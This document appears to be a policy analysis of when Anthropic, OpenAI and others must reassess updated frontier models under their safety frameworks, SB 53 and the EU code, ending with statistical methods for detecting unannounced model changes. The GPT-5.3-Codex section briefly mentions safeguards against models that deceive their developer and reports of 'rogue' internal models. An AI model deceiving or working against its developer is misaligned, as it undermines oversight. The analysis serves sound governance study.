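Under version 1.0, Anthropic could run the required evaluation in stages and move on to harder tests only if the easier ones showed warning signs. A simple multiple-choice test might have been enough to satisfy the rule. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, a model that met either trigger needed a comprehensive assessment, in which Anthropic had to:

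- identify the most likely and serious ways in which someone could use the model to cause catastrophic harm;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that a realistic attacker could not draw out useful results, using versions of the model without safety training that might hide its abilities;
- forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round.

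Staff then compiled a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer based their decision on it. Anthropic's change from a three-month interval to a six-month one therefore came with much more work per assessment, so comparing the intervals alone exaggerates how far the company relaxed the rule.

The testing and the decision should "ideally be concluded within about a month" of the model reaching the trigger, which for a new model could happen in the middle of training. The words "ideally" and "about" keep this from being a firm deadline, so an assessment that took six weeks would be hard to call a breach.

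If the two executives decided to deploy a new model, they had to share the decision and the report with Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before going ahead. A new model that met the trigger therefore had to be assessed before release. An existing model could meet the trigger while customers were using it, and the policy did not require Anthropic to withdraw it during the assessment. Version 1.0 did require Anthropic to stop offering a deployed model to new customers, and to check existing uses for serious risks, if the model turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown and could pass the danger tests.

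Version 2.2 stated that "no further testing is necessary" below the trigger. Larch 4.3, at 3.4x, could have gone on sale without any new dangerous-capability tests and still complied with the policy. Establishing that the update was below 4x would have required some preliminary measurement, although the policy called for preliminary assessments only "as needed". Anthropic promised to publish key materials from its evaluations, but the passage on preliminary assessments did not require it to announce that an update had fallen below the trigger.

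The exemption applied only to models that met neither trigger, so an update with 1.5x the effective compute could still require a comprehensive assessment if six months had passed since the last one. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment when neither trigger was met, but was not required to.

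## Triggers that depend on the developer's judgement

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped using a set multiple of effective compute to decide when to test a model again, and Anthropic did the same in February 2026. Each company now judges whether an update is capable or risky enough to need new work. An outsider therefore needs to know who makes that judgement, which earlier model the developer compares the update with, and what the developer must publish afterwards.

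### OpenAI's test for a covered deployment

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a deployment, whether of a new model or a changed one, if there is a "plausible chance" that the model will reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks at that level. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protections against each and the risk that remains. OpenAI calls these deployments covered deployments and must run its automated evaluations on the model before release.

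The "plausible chance" standard is easy to meet, since OpenAI does not have to think the model will probably reach the threshold. But the condition about Safeguards Reports can exclude many updates. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, follows OpenAI's rule. It has classified Larch 4 as High in biology and written a Safeguards Report for that risk. Larch 4.1 is better at biology but still far from Critical. The existing report covers the High level, so the improvement in biology doesn't make Larch 4.1 a covered deployment. The framework would apply if Larch 4.1 might also reach High in cybersecurity, where Larch has no report.

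The more Safeguards Reports a developer has, the fewer updates meet the general test. That is reasonable if the safeguards work as well on the new version as on the old one. It's hard to tell from the framework how effective the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, called the proposed safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but said it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

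OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally, such as o1 or o3;
- any agentic system that substantially extends the frontier of capability, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use;
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply;
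- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

The example about deployment conditions improves on a compute trigger because it can cover a new tool or a new kind of access even when the weights stay the same. The example about incremental updates is oddly worded. Read literally, it would not cover a big improvement that OpenAI had planned, because the increase would be significant but not unexpected. However, the list only illustrates the general test, so an update with an expected jump in capability is still covered if it has a plausible chance of reaching an unaddressed threshold.

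OpenAI also has to know that an update is much more capable before the example applies, but the framework guarantees dangerous-capability tests only for models that it already covers. OpenAI must therefore spot the increase some other way, such as through ordinary benchmarks or forecasts made during training. The framework doesn't specify which method to use, how large the increase has to be, or which baseline model to compare against.

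The footnote ordinarily exempts variants of models below High from additional safety measures, but not if there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. It doesn't specify whether these measures include evaluations. It also doesn't cover variants of models at or above High, so it wouldn't exempt a distilled version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classified as Critical in cybersecurity.

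If it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so an internal record should exist for any update that reached the group. OpenAI does not promise to publish a decision that an update fell outside the framework.

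### What happened to the compute multiple

When OpenAI introduced the beta framework in 2023, it promised to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted at the time in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). Section 3.2 of version 2, which sets the scope of testing, sets no such compute interval. Instead, OpenAI will choose "an appropriate checkpoint" for testing if forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development. OpenAI therefore judges both whether a model needs testing during development and at which checkpoint to test it.

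None of the 12 items in the changelog mentions the removal of the 2x interval, though one explains the new distinction between automated evaluations and deep dives. The introduction to version 2 probably gives the reason. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities without as much training as before, and let the company release better models more often. A trigger based on training computation would miss some of those gains.

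OpenAI's other document, the Frontier Governance Framework, has a separate rule for models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI will update a model's Model Report, the record of its risk assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. The framework's examples include further post-training, riskier use of the model, riskier integration into OpenAI's systems and a serious incident.

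For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It will not consider an update necessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exception could apply often, because at the pace Sullivan measured for late 2026 (one OpenAI flagship every 51 days), the company would be within a month of its next flagship more than half the time. OpenAI also says it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but does not commit to doing so.

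### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover every model that Anthropic offers to the public and some that it uses only internally. It includes each model's evaluation results and safeguards, an assessment of the overall risk, and an explanation of whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic can analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping, so a point release doesn't always need a separate analysis.

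Anthropic states in version 3.4 that it will not publish a Risk Report with each new model, "unlike system cards". An incremental update can therefore be on sale for months before a Risk Report covers it. Until July 2026 the longest wait was six months. Under version 3.4, each report can describe the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, so if Anthropic released a model the day after that date, the next report might not appear until about seven months after the release. A model that Anthropic introduced and withdrew between two coverage dates might never appear in a report. Sullivan's figure for Anthropic in the same period is a flagship every 26 days, or about seven in six months.

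A separate rule partly fills this gap. When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than the models it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis of that model. Version 3.4 calls this analysis an off-cycle update, and Anthropic can include it in a system card.

Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment of any update that met the trigger. The current rule requires a published analysis but doesn't specify any tests to support it. The formal steps for a Risk Report, such as internal critique and approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also don't apply to off-cycle updates. However, version 2.2 let Anthropic conclude privately that an update fell below the trigger. If an update meets the current trigger, Anthropic must publish the analysis, and failing to do so would be a breach.

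Anthropic's rule uses the word "determine", so the duty to reassess begins only when Anthropic itself concludes that an update is far more capable than its predecessors. An outsider who shows that an update is that capable has not shown that Anthropic broke its policy. OpenAI's test is firmer in this respect because it depends on whether the update has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, which outsiders can argue about with evidence.

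Anthropic's public trigger also depends only on capability. Opening a restricted model to everyone or removing a safeguard would not require an off-cycle update, because neither change makes the model more capable. Anthropic does promise to track noteworthy changes to the safeguards described in a Risk Report, but it would generally report them in the next Risk Report.

For a model it uses only internally, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research well above those of any model it has publicly analyzed. An outsider usually can't tell when the 30 days began, because they start with Anthropic's own determination.

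### What version 3.3 changed

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 called for comparing a new public model with the models in "the most recent Risk Report". Version 3.4 calls for comparing it with all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another "public artifact". The relevant risks concern chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, and automated research and development.

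The new wording almost certainly dates from version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026. Anthropic said that version refined its approach to off-cycle updates. The changelog entry for version 3.2 covers only the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and none of the five changes listed for version 3.4 concerns off-cycle updates. Anyone judging a release from the last week of May can confirm the date with Anthropic's redline.

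In practice, the baseline can now move between Risk Reports, which sensibly avoids duplicate discussions. Suppose Larch publishes a Risk Report in January and releases a much stronger model in March, with a thorough system card. In April it releases a slightly improved version. Under the old wording, Larch owes another discussion because the April model is still significantly more capable than anything in the January report, even though Larch analyzed a nearly identical model a month earlier.

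### Whether a thin addendum resets the baseline

The new wording sets no minimum depth for the earlier analysis, which becomes a problem when a developer releases many small updates. Suppose a developer called Larch measures capability on an internal index and treats a lead of 10 points as significant. It covers its model Larch 4 in a full Risk Report, then releases three updates before the next Risk Report. Each update has an addendum with one paragraph on biological risk.

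| Release | Index score | Lead over Larch 4 | Lead over the best model already analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch 4.1 | 106 | 6 | 6 |
| Larch 4.2 | 112 | 12 | 6 |
| Larch 4.3 | 118 | 18 | 6 |

Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, the trigger depends on a model's lead over Larch 4. Larch 4.2 and Larch 4.3 both lead by more than 10 points, so Larch must explain how each affects the conclusions of its Risk Report. Under version 3.4, if the addenda count as public analyses, the relevant lead never exceeds six points and Larch owes no off-cycle update. This could continue until the next Risk Report.

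The literal text supports Larch. An addendum is a public artifact, and the text joins the three kinds of risk with "or", so a paragraph on biology could make Larch 4.1 part of the baseline even if Larch had never considered whether the model could automate research. If Larch had not published the first addendum, Larch 4 would have remained the baseline and Larch 4.2 would have met the trigger.

The best counterargument is that an addendum hasn't "analyzed" anything new if it merely asserts that the January conclusions still hold. This is a fair reading, and an outsider should apply it to any document that gives neither results nor reasons for the version in question. But it has little force against a short analysis that gives even a weak reason. Anthropic's policy also leaves judgement calls on interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so the company would settle the question itself.

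A thin addendum can therefore reset the baseline, though only for off-cycle updates. The developer must still cover the model in the next Risk Report, with evaluation evidence, if it still offers the model. The risk is greatest in the months between reports, when small updates can add up to a large change that no single document examines in depth.

### The triggers compared

The table sets out the rules for publicly released models. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 of Anthropic's policy appear where their changelog entries place them.

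| Framework | Trigger | Who decides | Baseline | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that no Safeguards Report addresses | Safety Advisory Group, if coverage is unclear | Existing Capabilities and Safeguards Reports; no baseline model for incremental updates | Results for "major deployments" |
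| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (models under the EU AI Act) | Reasonable grounds to believe the case for accepting the risks no longer holds | OpenAI | The current Model Report | Details of the assessment when a model launches |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.2 | "Significantly more capable" | Anthropic | Models in the most recent Risk Report | A discussion of how the model affects that report's analysis |
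| Anthropic 3.3 and 3.4 | "Significantly more capable" | Anthropic | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analyzed | An analysis of the model's relevant risks |

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also left the timing to the developer, with only an intention to evaluate the most powerful models "regularly". That version applies only to releases between February 4 and September 21, 2025.

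The choice of baseline can greatly affect which models a framework covers. The version of Meta's framework published in early 2025 covered only models that exceed the frontier, which depends on what other companies have released. A Meta model could be much better than its predecessor and still fall outside the framework if a competitor already had an equally good model. Checking dates is most important for xAI's triggers, because the company explained none of the revisions that Zhu studied.

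### The dispute over fixed triggers

The developers' main argument against a compute trigger is that compute is the wrong measure, and they are largely right. New post-training can make a model much better at a dangerous task while barely changing the usual measure of effective compute. But this argument doesn't rule out other numerical triggers. A developer could commit to testing any update that raises a model's score on a named benchmark by a stated amount. OpenAI already sets threshold scores in advance for its automated evaluations, but not for deciding which updates to evaluate.

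OpenAI also argues that frequent releases call for evaluations that scale. That is a good reason not to commission a laboratory study for every point release, but a much weaker one for running the automated tests on only some updates, since OpenAI adopted those tests because they suit a fast schedule. If OpenAI can run them often, it could run them on every update instead of judging in advance which ones need them.

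Anthropic's objection to fixed dates comes from experience. In its first-year review, published in October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, having used the extra time to improve elicitation. It also admitted that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic had an interest in a longer interval, but it was disclosing its own failings, which makes the account more credible. The episode supports giving testers more time, as Anthropic concluded when it moved to six months. But it doesn't show that deadlines are useless, since without one nobody could have established that Anthropic was late.

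Another defense of version 3.0 is that the old commitments were never as firm as they seemed. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, likewise preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep in its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. But it noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and it worried that other companies would use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

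thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was less forgiving, arguing that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky's reply does not fully answer this. A company can reserve the right to change a promise and still mislead people who plan around it. Yet thezvi had also seen the weakness of fixed rules. In the 2023 post on OpenAI's beta framework, thezvi warned that a company can treat safety requirements as boxes to check and so destroy their value. A developer with a 4x trigger could stop at 3.9x.

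The most serious objection to discretionary triggers is that the company deciding whether an update needs reassessment also wants to release it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has some protections against this. Staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously, at least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review could reveal that nobody at the company had considered whether an update met the trigger. Because it covers procedure and not substance, it is unlikely to assess whether a decision about the trigger was correct.

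In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the model's risk of sabotage. When it launched the previous version, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that version's capabilities. Anthropic still had to judge what "clearly exceeding" meant, but it had specified the baseline model and the document it would publish. Specifying both makes a discretionary trigger much easier to check, even without a numerical threshold.

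Numerical triggers were not always easy to check either. Outsiders could tell roughly when six months had passed, but they rarely had the data to calculate effective compute, so dropping the 4x multiple made little difference to their everyday monitoring. It would matter more if internal evidence came out through a leak or an investigation. In 2025, a document showing a fivefold gain in effective compute since the last comprehensive assessment would have proved that a new one was due. Under the current policy, Anthropic could reply to the same evidence that it had not determined the gain to be significant.

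## Legal duties when a frontier model is modified

Safety frameworks were voluntary for most of their history, so a developer that ignored its own reassessment trigger did not break the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to follow a published framework. It also requires a public report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model. In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on developers, and most large developers meet them by following a code of practice. Neither set of rules applied when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

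### California's transparency report

Section 22757.12(c) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a transparency report before or at the same time as a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Every report gives basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and general restrictions. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also summarize:

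- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own framework, and their results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report.

The law requires a report summarizing whatever assessments the developer carried out under its framework, but does not itself require a new test. If the framework does not require a new assessment of an update, the developer could probably comply by saying so and citing its earlier results.

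Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A modified model that only the developer's own staff use therefore needs no transparency report. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

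### Which updates count as frontier models

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. An update's total therefore includes the computation used to train the model it builds on, so a developer cannot avoid the law by counting only the latest round of post-training.

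A model can also cross the compute threshold through updates alone. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, trains Larch 3 with 9.2 × 10^25 operations and then runs two rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 5 × 10^24. The first brings the total to 9.7 × 10^25 and the second to 1.02 × 10^26, so only the version after the second round is a frontier model. The natural reading is that this version is a new frontier model and needs a report however small the improvement, because it can't be a modified version of an existing frontier model if its predecessor wasn't one.

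Distilled models are harder to classify because the definition counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs is not clearly a modified version of the teacher. If the teacher's computation doesn't count, a capable student trained with little compute of its own could stay below 10^26 operations and outside the reporting duty. A quantized model is easier to classify because it is an altered copy of the original, so it should inherit the original's compute total.

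Outsiders can rarely check these totals. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, among other factors, whether people outside the developer can verify that the law applies. "Substantially modified" is not on the list of definitions to review.

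### What "substantially modified" means

California's section 22757.12(a)(6) requires each large developer's framework to describe how the developer determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report. The Legislature did not define the phrase itself. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes this requirement as a duty to define the term. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report but don't need a framework, so they have to apply the phrase without a published test.

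OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its official framework under SB 53, contains no explicit criterion for when a modified model needs an updated report, because OpenAI limits its rule on updating reports to models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI could reply that it uses its optional lighter tests on updated models to decide whether a report needs updating. But that is a procedure, not a standard, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether a particular update should have had a report. There is a reasonable argument that the framework falls short of section 22757.12(a)(6).

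The law also doesn't specify which earlier version to compare an update with. The most sensible baseline is the last version that had a transparency report, because otherwise small updates would never add up to a substantial one.

SB 53 also does not limit substantial modifications to gains in capability. Removing a model's safeguards could count as one, although it would not meet Anthropic's capability-based trigger. It is less clear whether adding new tools would count, because the law refers to a modified version of a model, not of the product around it.

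The word "new" is also undefined. Applying it to every release with its own weights and name, however small the change, is arguable but goes too far for ordinary point releases. If every new set of weights made a new model, the legislature would have had little reason to mention substantially modified versions.

### The duty to follow a published framework

The most important part of SB 53 for reassessment may be the requirement that large developers "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer that commits in its framework to retesting certain updates breaks the law if it skips those tests, even if the update is harmless.

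The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. The law does not specify how to count violations. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they must publish transparency reports.

An outsider first has to establish which document is binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic named its Frontier Compliance Framework as its framework under the law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. If Anthropic failed to publish an analysis of a "significantly more capable" model, it would therefore break its policy, but it would break the law only if the compliance framework contained a similar promise on the release date.

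Voluntary policies still have some legal weight. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document the statement concerns. A large developer that falsely claimed to have retested an update could face a penalty for the claim itself. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption covers only statements, so it would not excuse a developer's failure to run tests that its framework required.

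Proof of a violation would usually have to come from inside the company. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff, Kodama and Chen (2026) note that California employees are protected from retaliation if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53, such as a breach of the developer's published safety policy. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement in late amendments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

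### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks and concerned a point release, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February 2026. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold. It was the first launch to get that classification.

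The classification had consequences beyond cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had noted that cybersecurity was the only category in version 2 of the framework that triggered safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model that deceives its developer or works against it. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards and had therefore broken commitments that SB 53 made binding. Nobody claimed that OpenAI had failed to test the model.

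Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had clarified in the system card that the safeguards were necessary only when High cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

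OpenAI's defense depends on both its reading of the rule and its judgement of the model's long-range autonomy. That judgement is open to doubt because OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert opinion. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong, because a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy OpenAI meant in its framework.

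Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. In the Midas Project's own article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. Gallagher adds that the developer acknowledged in the system card that the measures in place might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

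The timing also weakens OpenAI's position. OpenAI could have corrected the framework's wording before the release, as SB 53 allows, but instead put its interpretation in the document that accompanied the model. It should have followed the law's 30-day procedure for modifications if that interpretation changed what the framework required, but had no such duty if it was only explaining the existing text. Deciding whether the interpretation changed the requirements would take an authoritative reading of the text, and as Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release.

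The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use of its models.

A dispute over reassessment could easily go the same way. A developer that had skipped a test could reply that a phrase such as "plausible chance" or "significantly more capable" did not apply to its update. An outsider would then have to contest both what the phrase means and the facts about the model.

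Making frameworks binding also gives developers a reason to promise less. Gallagher describes Anthropic's compliance framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The article also quotes an opposing view from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to set good standards. His argument is persuasive on which tests to run or what score should cause concern, but less so on updates, since a law can require developers to set a clear criterion for retesting without choosing it for them. Section 22757.12(a)(6) already comes close to doing this for transparency reports, but a developer that writes a vague criterion is unlikely to violate it.

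### The European code of practice

The EU's rules start at a lower level of computation. According to Kodama and Chen, the AI Act's safety requirements apply to any company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). The chapter describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle", so a signatory's work continues after it releases a model.

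Signatories record their risk assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI updates this report only if the case for accepting a model's risks has changed, so a new version number alone does not trigger a report update.

OpenAI can also skip an update at its six-monthly check if the model is "similarly safe or safer", as defined in Appendix 2.2 of the code. Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test a new model, but Kodama and Chen note that Appendix 3.5 exempts models in this category.

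That concession helps a company that releases models quickly. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, with a model before its release. At Anthropic's pace in the second half of 2026, external evaluations of successive flagships would overlap almost continuously. Some relief for minor updates is sensible, but a developer's own judgement that an update is no more dangerous than an earlier model can then exempt the update from the external evaluation that would have tested that judgement.

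The code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are mandatory. Companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show the Commission that they comply in some other way. According to guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, these companies may face more requests for information, including details of modifications to their models "throughout their entire lifecycle".

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement and lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's measures. For updates made since then, the Commission can request internal evidence that the public would never see. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments when a model launches but does not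 promise to publish later updates to a Model Report, so the public may not be able to tell when a report has been properly updated.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires faster incident reporting and more detailed frameworks. The extra detail could make it easier to see how a developer decides that a modified model needs attention.

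### A point release with modest gains

Suppose a developer called Larch has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed the EU code. In January 2026 it released Larch 4, which was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and published a transparency report and a Model Report for it. In May it releases Larch 4.1, trained with another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The new version is slightly better at coding, and its safeguards are unchanged. In its SB 53 framework, Larch promises to run automated dangerous-capability tests on every release and defines a substantial modification as one that could move a model into a new risk tier.

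| Duty | Does Larch 4.1 trigger it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a transparency report | Probably not, if the tests show that no new risk tier is within reach |
| SB 53: follow the framework | Yes. Larch must run the automated tests it promised |
| SB 53: make no misleading statements | Yes, for anything Larch says about testing the update |
| EU code: update the Model Report because of the change | Probably not, because the reasons for accepting the risks still hold |
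| EU code: consider an update after six months | Yes, in July, but Larch can probably conclude that no update is necessary |
| EU code: use external evaluators | No, if Larch 4.1 is similarly safe or safer |
| RAISE Act | No, because the law was not yet in force |

The only new tests Larch clearly has to run are those its own framework requires. If Larch had promised tests only for updates it considers significant, it could legally release Larch 4.1 without new dangerous-capability tests, provided it had reasonable grounds to think the gains were modest. Larch might still publish a short system card, which would satisfy the reporting duty if the Attorney General later interpreted "substantially modified" more broadly.

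The answer changes if the gains are modest on average but large in a dangerous capability. If Larch 4.1 is slightly better at coding but much better at breaking into protected networks, it could approach a new risk tier. Larch would then probably have to publish a transparency report in California and conduct a new risk assessment under the EU code, even if the version number and amount of extra training were the same.

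## How to detect that a deployed model has changed

When a developer announces an update, its records usually establish the date. An outsider has to compare a model's outputs statistically to find an unannounced update or to check that a supposedly fixed model hasn't changed. These tests are cheap, but they detect harmless changes as readily as dangerous ones.

### Names, snapshots and release notes

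Companies that build products on OpenAI's models name a model in every request to its application programming interface (API). The name can be dated, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, or general, such as gpt-realtime-mini. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists many of the occasions when the company redirected a general name to a new snapshot. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI pointed gpt-realtime-mini to a December 2025 snapshot and gave customers the dated name of the previous one. An outsider can easily study such an update because both versions remain available for side-by-side tests.

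Changes to chat-latest, which points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses, are harder to track. OpenAI logged six snapshots for it between May 5 and November 24, 2026, but the entries give no dated name for any of them. Anyone who wants to compare two snapshots must therefore have saved outputs from the first before OpenAI switched to the second.

OpenAI's promise about fixed versions has become looser. A forum post, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes a 2023 statement that each pinned model is "stable, meaning that we won't make changes that impact the outputs". OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, offers snapshots so that "performance and behavior remain consistent". A faster version that words its answers slightly differently could satisfy the second promise but not the first. The page lists only one snapshot, gpt-6-astra, which has no date in its name,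 so customers couldn't tell from the name if OpenAI replaced the weights.

OpenAI has changed how other models behave without renaming them. On September 25, 2026, it fixed an image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which improved their results on visual tasks, including operating a computer. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI reserves much more freedom. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company says it periodically adjusts how long its reasoning models think by default, and it has repeatedly changed the tone of a model that kept its name. (The best-known cases are the GPT-4o updates of 2025.) The notes are also incomplete:

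- On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, accidentally including the Extended setting. It listed the change in an entry dated February 4, when it restored that setting.
- On June 6, 2025, OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had published no entry for the deployment.
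- As of late August 2026, the notes had no entry for the chat-latest updates of June 24 and August 6, which appear only in the API changelog.

Both documents are therefore worth checking. OpenAI's deprecations page lists models due for retirement and shows how long an old version will remain available for testing. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but lists GPT-4.1 with three months' notice, from October 14, 2026, to January 14, 2027. After that, outsiders can no longer run new tests on it through the standard API. The API's list of models includes the same shutdown dates in a machine-readable field.

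According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), providers typically offer pinned versions, and customers tend to rely on them. An outsider should check whether each developer's promise to keep a pinned version unchanged covers only the weights or also the hardware, default instructions and filters around them.

### Comparing outputs from two dates

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one partly at random. An unchanged model can therefore answer the same prompt differently every time. The question is whether answers from two dates differ by more than chance would explain, which statisticians call a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a version that needs only the model's text:

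1. Fix the prompts and settings. Gao and colleagues used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt on each date, or 250 answers per date.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting the positions where both have the same token.
4. Compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two sets of answers.
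5. Pool the answers, assign them to the two dates at random and recompute the MMD. Repeat this about 1,000 times to see how large the distance gets when the date makes no difference.
6. Conclude that the model has changed if the real MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

In words, the distance is:

MMD = average match within date 1 + average match within date 2 − 2 × average match across dates

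Suppose two answers from March match at 20 positions on average, two from June match at 22, and a March answer and a June answer match at 18. The MMD is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and the MMD would be close to zero.

Gao and colleagues quantized and watermarked open-weight models to measure the test's power, the share of real changes it detects. The median power was 77.4%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on code. After one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were Wikipedia passages. An outsider therefore doesn't need to guess which skill the developer was working on to detect a change.

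Results were less encouraging in the later paper *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). The test's power to detect quantization of smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about what guessing would achieve, so a negative result is weak evidence that nothing changed. The MMD was also sometimes large between two copies of the same model running on different software.

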